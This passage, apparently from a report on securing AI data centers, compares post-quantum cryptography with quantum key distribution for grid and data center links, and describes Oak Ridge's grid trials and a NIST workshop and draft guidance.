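The institute says it aims to apply cyber-informed engineering to "every layer" of a data center. The security panel at its February workshop had speakers from Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the Tennessee Valley Authority and a consultancy, but none from Idaho National Laboratory. A useful first result would be a published design for one cooling loop, with a test in which Oak Ridge's engineers give the controller false readings and measure the effects on the water and the chips.

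### Two meanings of "quantum-safe"

Computers that don't already share a secret key usually establish one with public-key encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve the most widely used of these problems. An eavesdropper could record encrypted traffic today and read it once such a machine exists.

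Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and medical records may still be sensitive in ten years, so operators should protect such long-lived secrets against quantum computers now. A utility's request to cut 30 megawatts is not worth reading the next day, but it has to be genuine when it arrives. Operators therefore have more time to replace the digital signatures on grid commands.

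The simpler protection is post-quantum cryptography, which replaces the vulnerable mathematics with problems that researchers think even quantum computers can't solve. It runs on ordinary computers and works over any distance. The US National Security Agency has chosen such algorithms for the government's most sensitive systems, according to its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*. Their security depends on experts being right that the new problems are hard.

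Quantum key distribution uses physics instead. In the basic version, a sender encodes each bit in a single particle of light, using one of two settings at random, and the receiver measures it with a randomly chosen setting. They then compare settings publicly, without revealing the bits, and keep only the bits for which the settings matched. An eavesdropper who intercepts a particle has to guess the setting, and is wrong half the time. A wrong guess disturbs the particle, which gives the receiver the wrong bit in half of those cases. Intercepting everything therefore causes errors in a quarter of the bits that the two sides keep. If they compare n of those bits, the chance that they see no error is:

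(3/4)ⁿ

With 20 bits, the chance is about 0.3%. Real equipment makes some errors of its own, so users discard the key only when the error rate is unusually high.

Oak Ridge began working on grid security years before the institute existed. The Chattanooga utility EPB asked the laboratory for help securing its grid, and researchers from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the company Qubitekk tested quantum keys on an isolated part of EPB's fiber network. The laboratory's *Holding the quantum keys, innovation helps keep the power grid safe* reports that systems with different hardware and software worked together without interrupting service. *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (2021) describes the first use of quantum keys to prove that grid messages are genuine, also on a utility's working fiber.

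Quantum key distribution has practical limits. *Quantum Key Distribution Applicability to Smart Grid Cybersecurity Systems* (Grice, Olama et al., 2025), a paper mostly from Oak Ridge, reports that commercial systems work easily up to about 50 kilometers. Longer links produce keys much more slowly, and very long ones need a chain of relay stations that the user has to trust. The systems work best on fiber that carries nothing else, and one detector can cost $20,000 or more. An eavesdropper can also stop key production by disturbing the light.

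A connection between a data center and its utility's control room avoids several of these problems. It is often short, it links the same two places for decades, and the site already has fiber. Grice and colleagues rated homes poorly on fiber and on the amount of equipment needed, but neither objection applies to a single large customer. Ten key bits a second is enough for two new 256-bit keys a minute, which is plenty for grid commands. The fastest systems produce only around a million bits a second, too few to provide one key bit for every bit of a data center's main traffic, but they can supply keys for ordinary encryption of it.

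The NSA does not recommend quantum key distribution for national security systems, while Grice and colleagues see it as a complement to existing tools where it has a clear advantage. Most data centers should start with post-quantum software, since quantum key distribution still needs a separate method to authenticate both ends of a link. The institute plans to extend "quantum-safe" technology into data center networks but has not specified whether it means quantum key distribution or post-quantum software.

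### NIST's July workshop

NIST held a virtual workshop on AI data center security on 22 and 23 July 2026. The Department of War's supercomputing program helped to organize the workshop. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists computing, power, construction, physical security and supply chains among the topics.

Noah Pavuk of Oak Ridge gave a talk on providing and securing AI services on supercomputers, and co-chaired a discussion of computing infrastructure with Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services. The NIST agenda does not mention the institute, and lists nobody from Oak Ridge as a speaker or chair in the sessions on facilities or supply chains, which are closer to the institute's work.

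NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft four days after the workshop ended and took comments until 25 September. The draft builds on NIST's earlier guidance for supercomputers. That guidance suits a laboratory like Oak Ridge, but the draft explains why it isn't enough for commercial AI sites, where many customers may share the same processors, and the customers, model owners and building operator don't necessarily trust one another.

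Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that an attack on power or cooling can shut down a data center, but they leave those systems, the building and its supply chain to a separate NIST effort. Oak Ridge has a cooling plant, a grid laboratory and security staff on one campus, so it could contribute measurements from real equipment to that effort.
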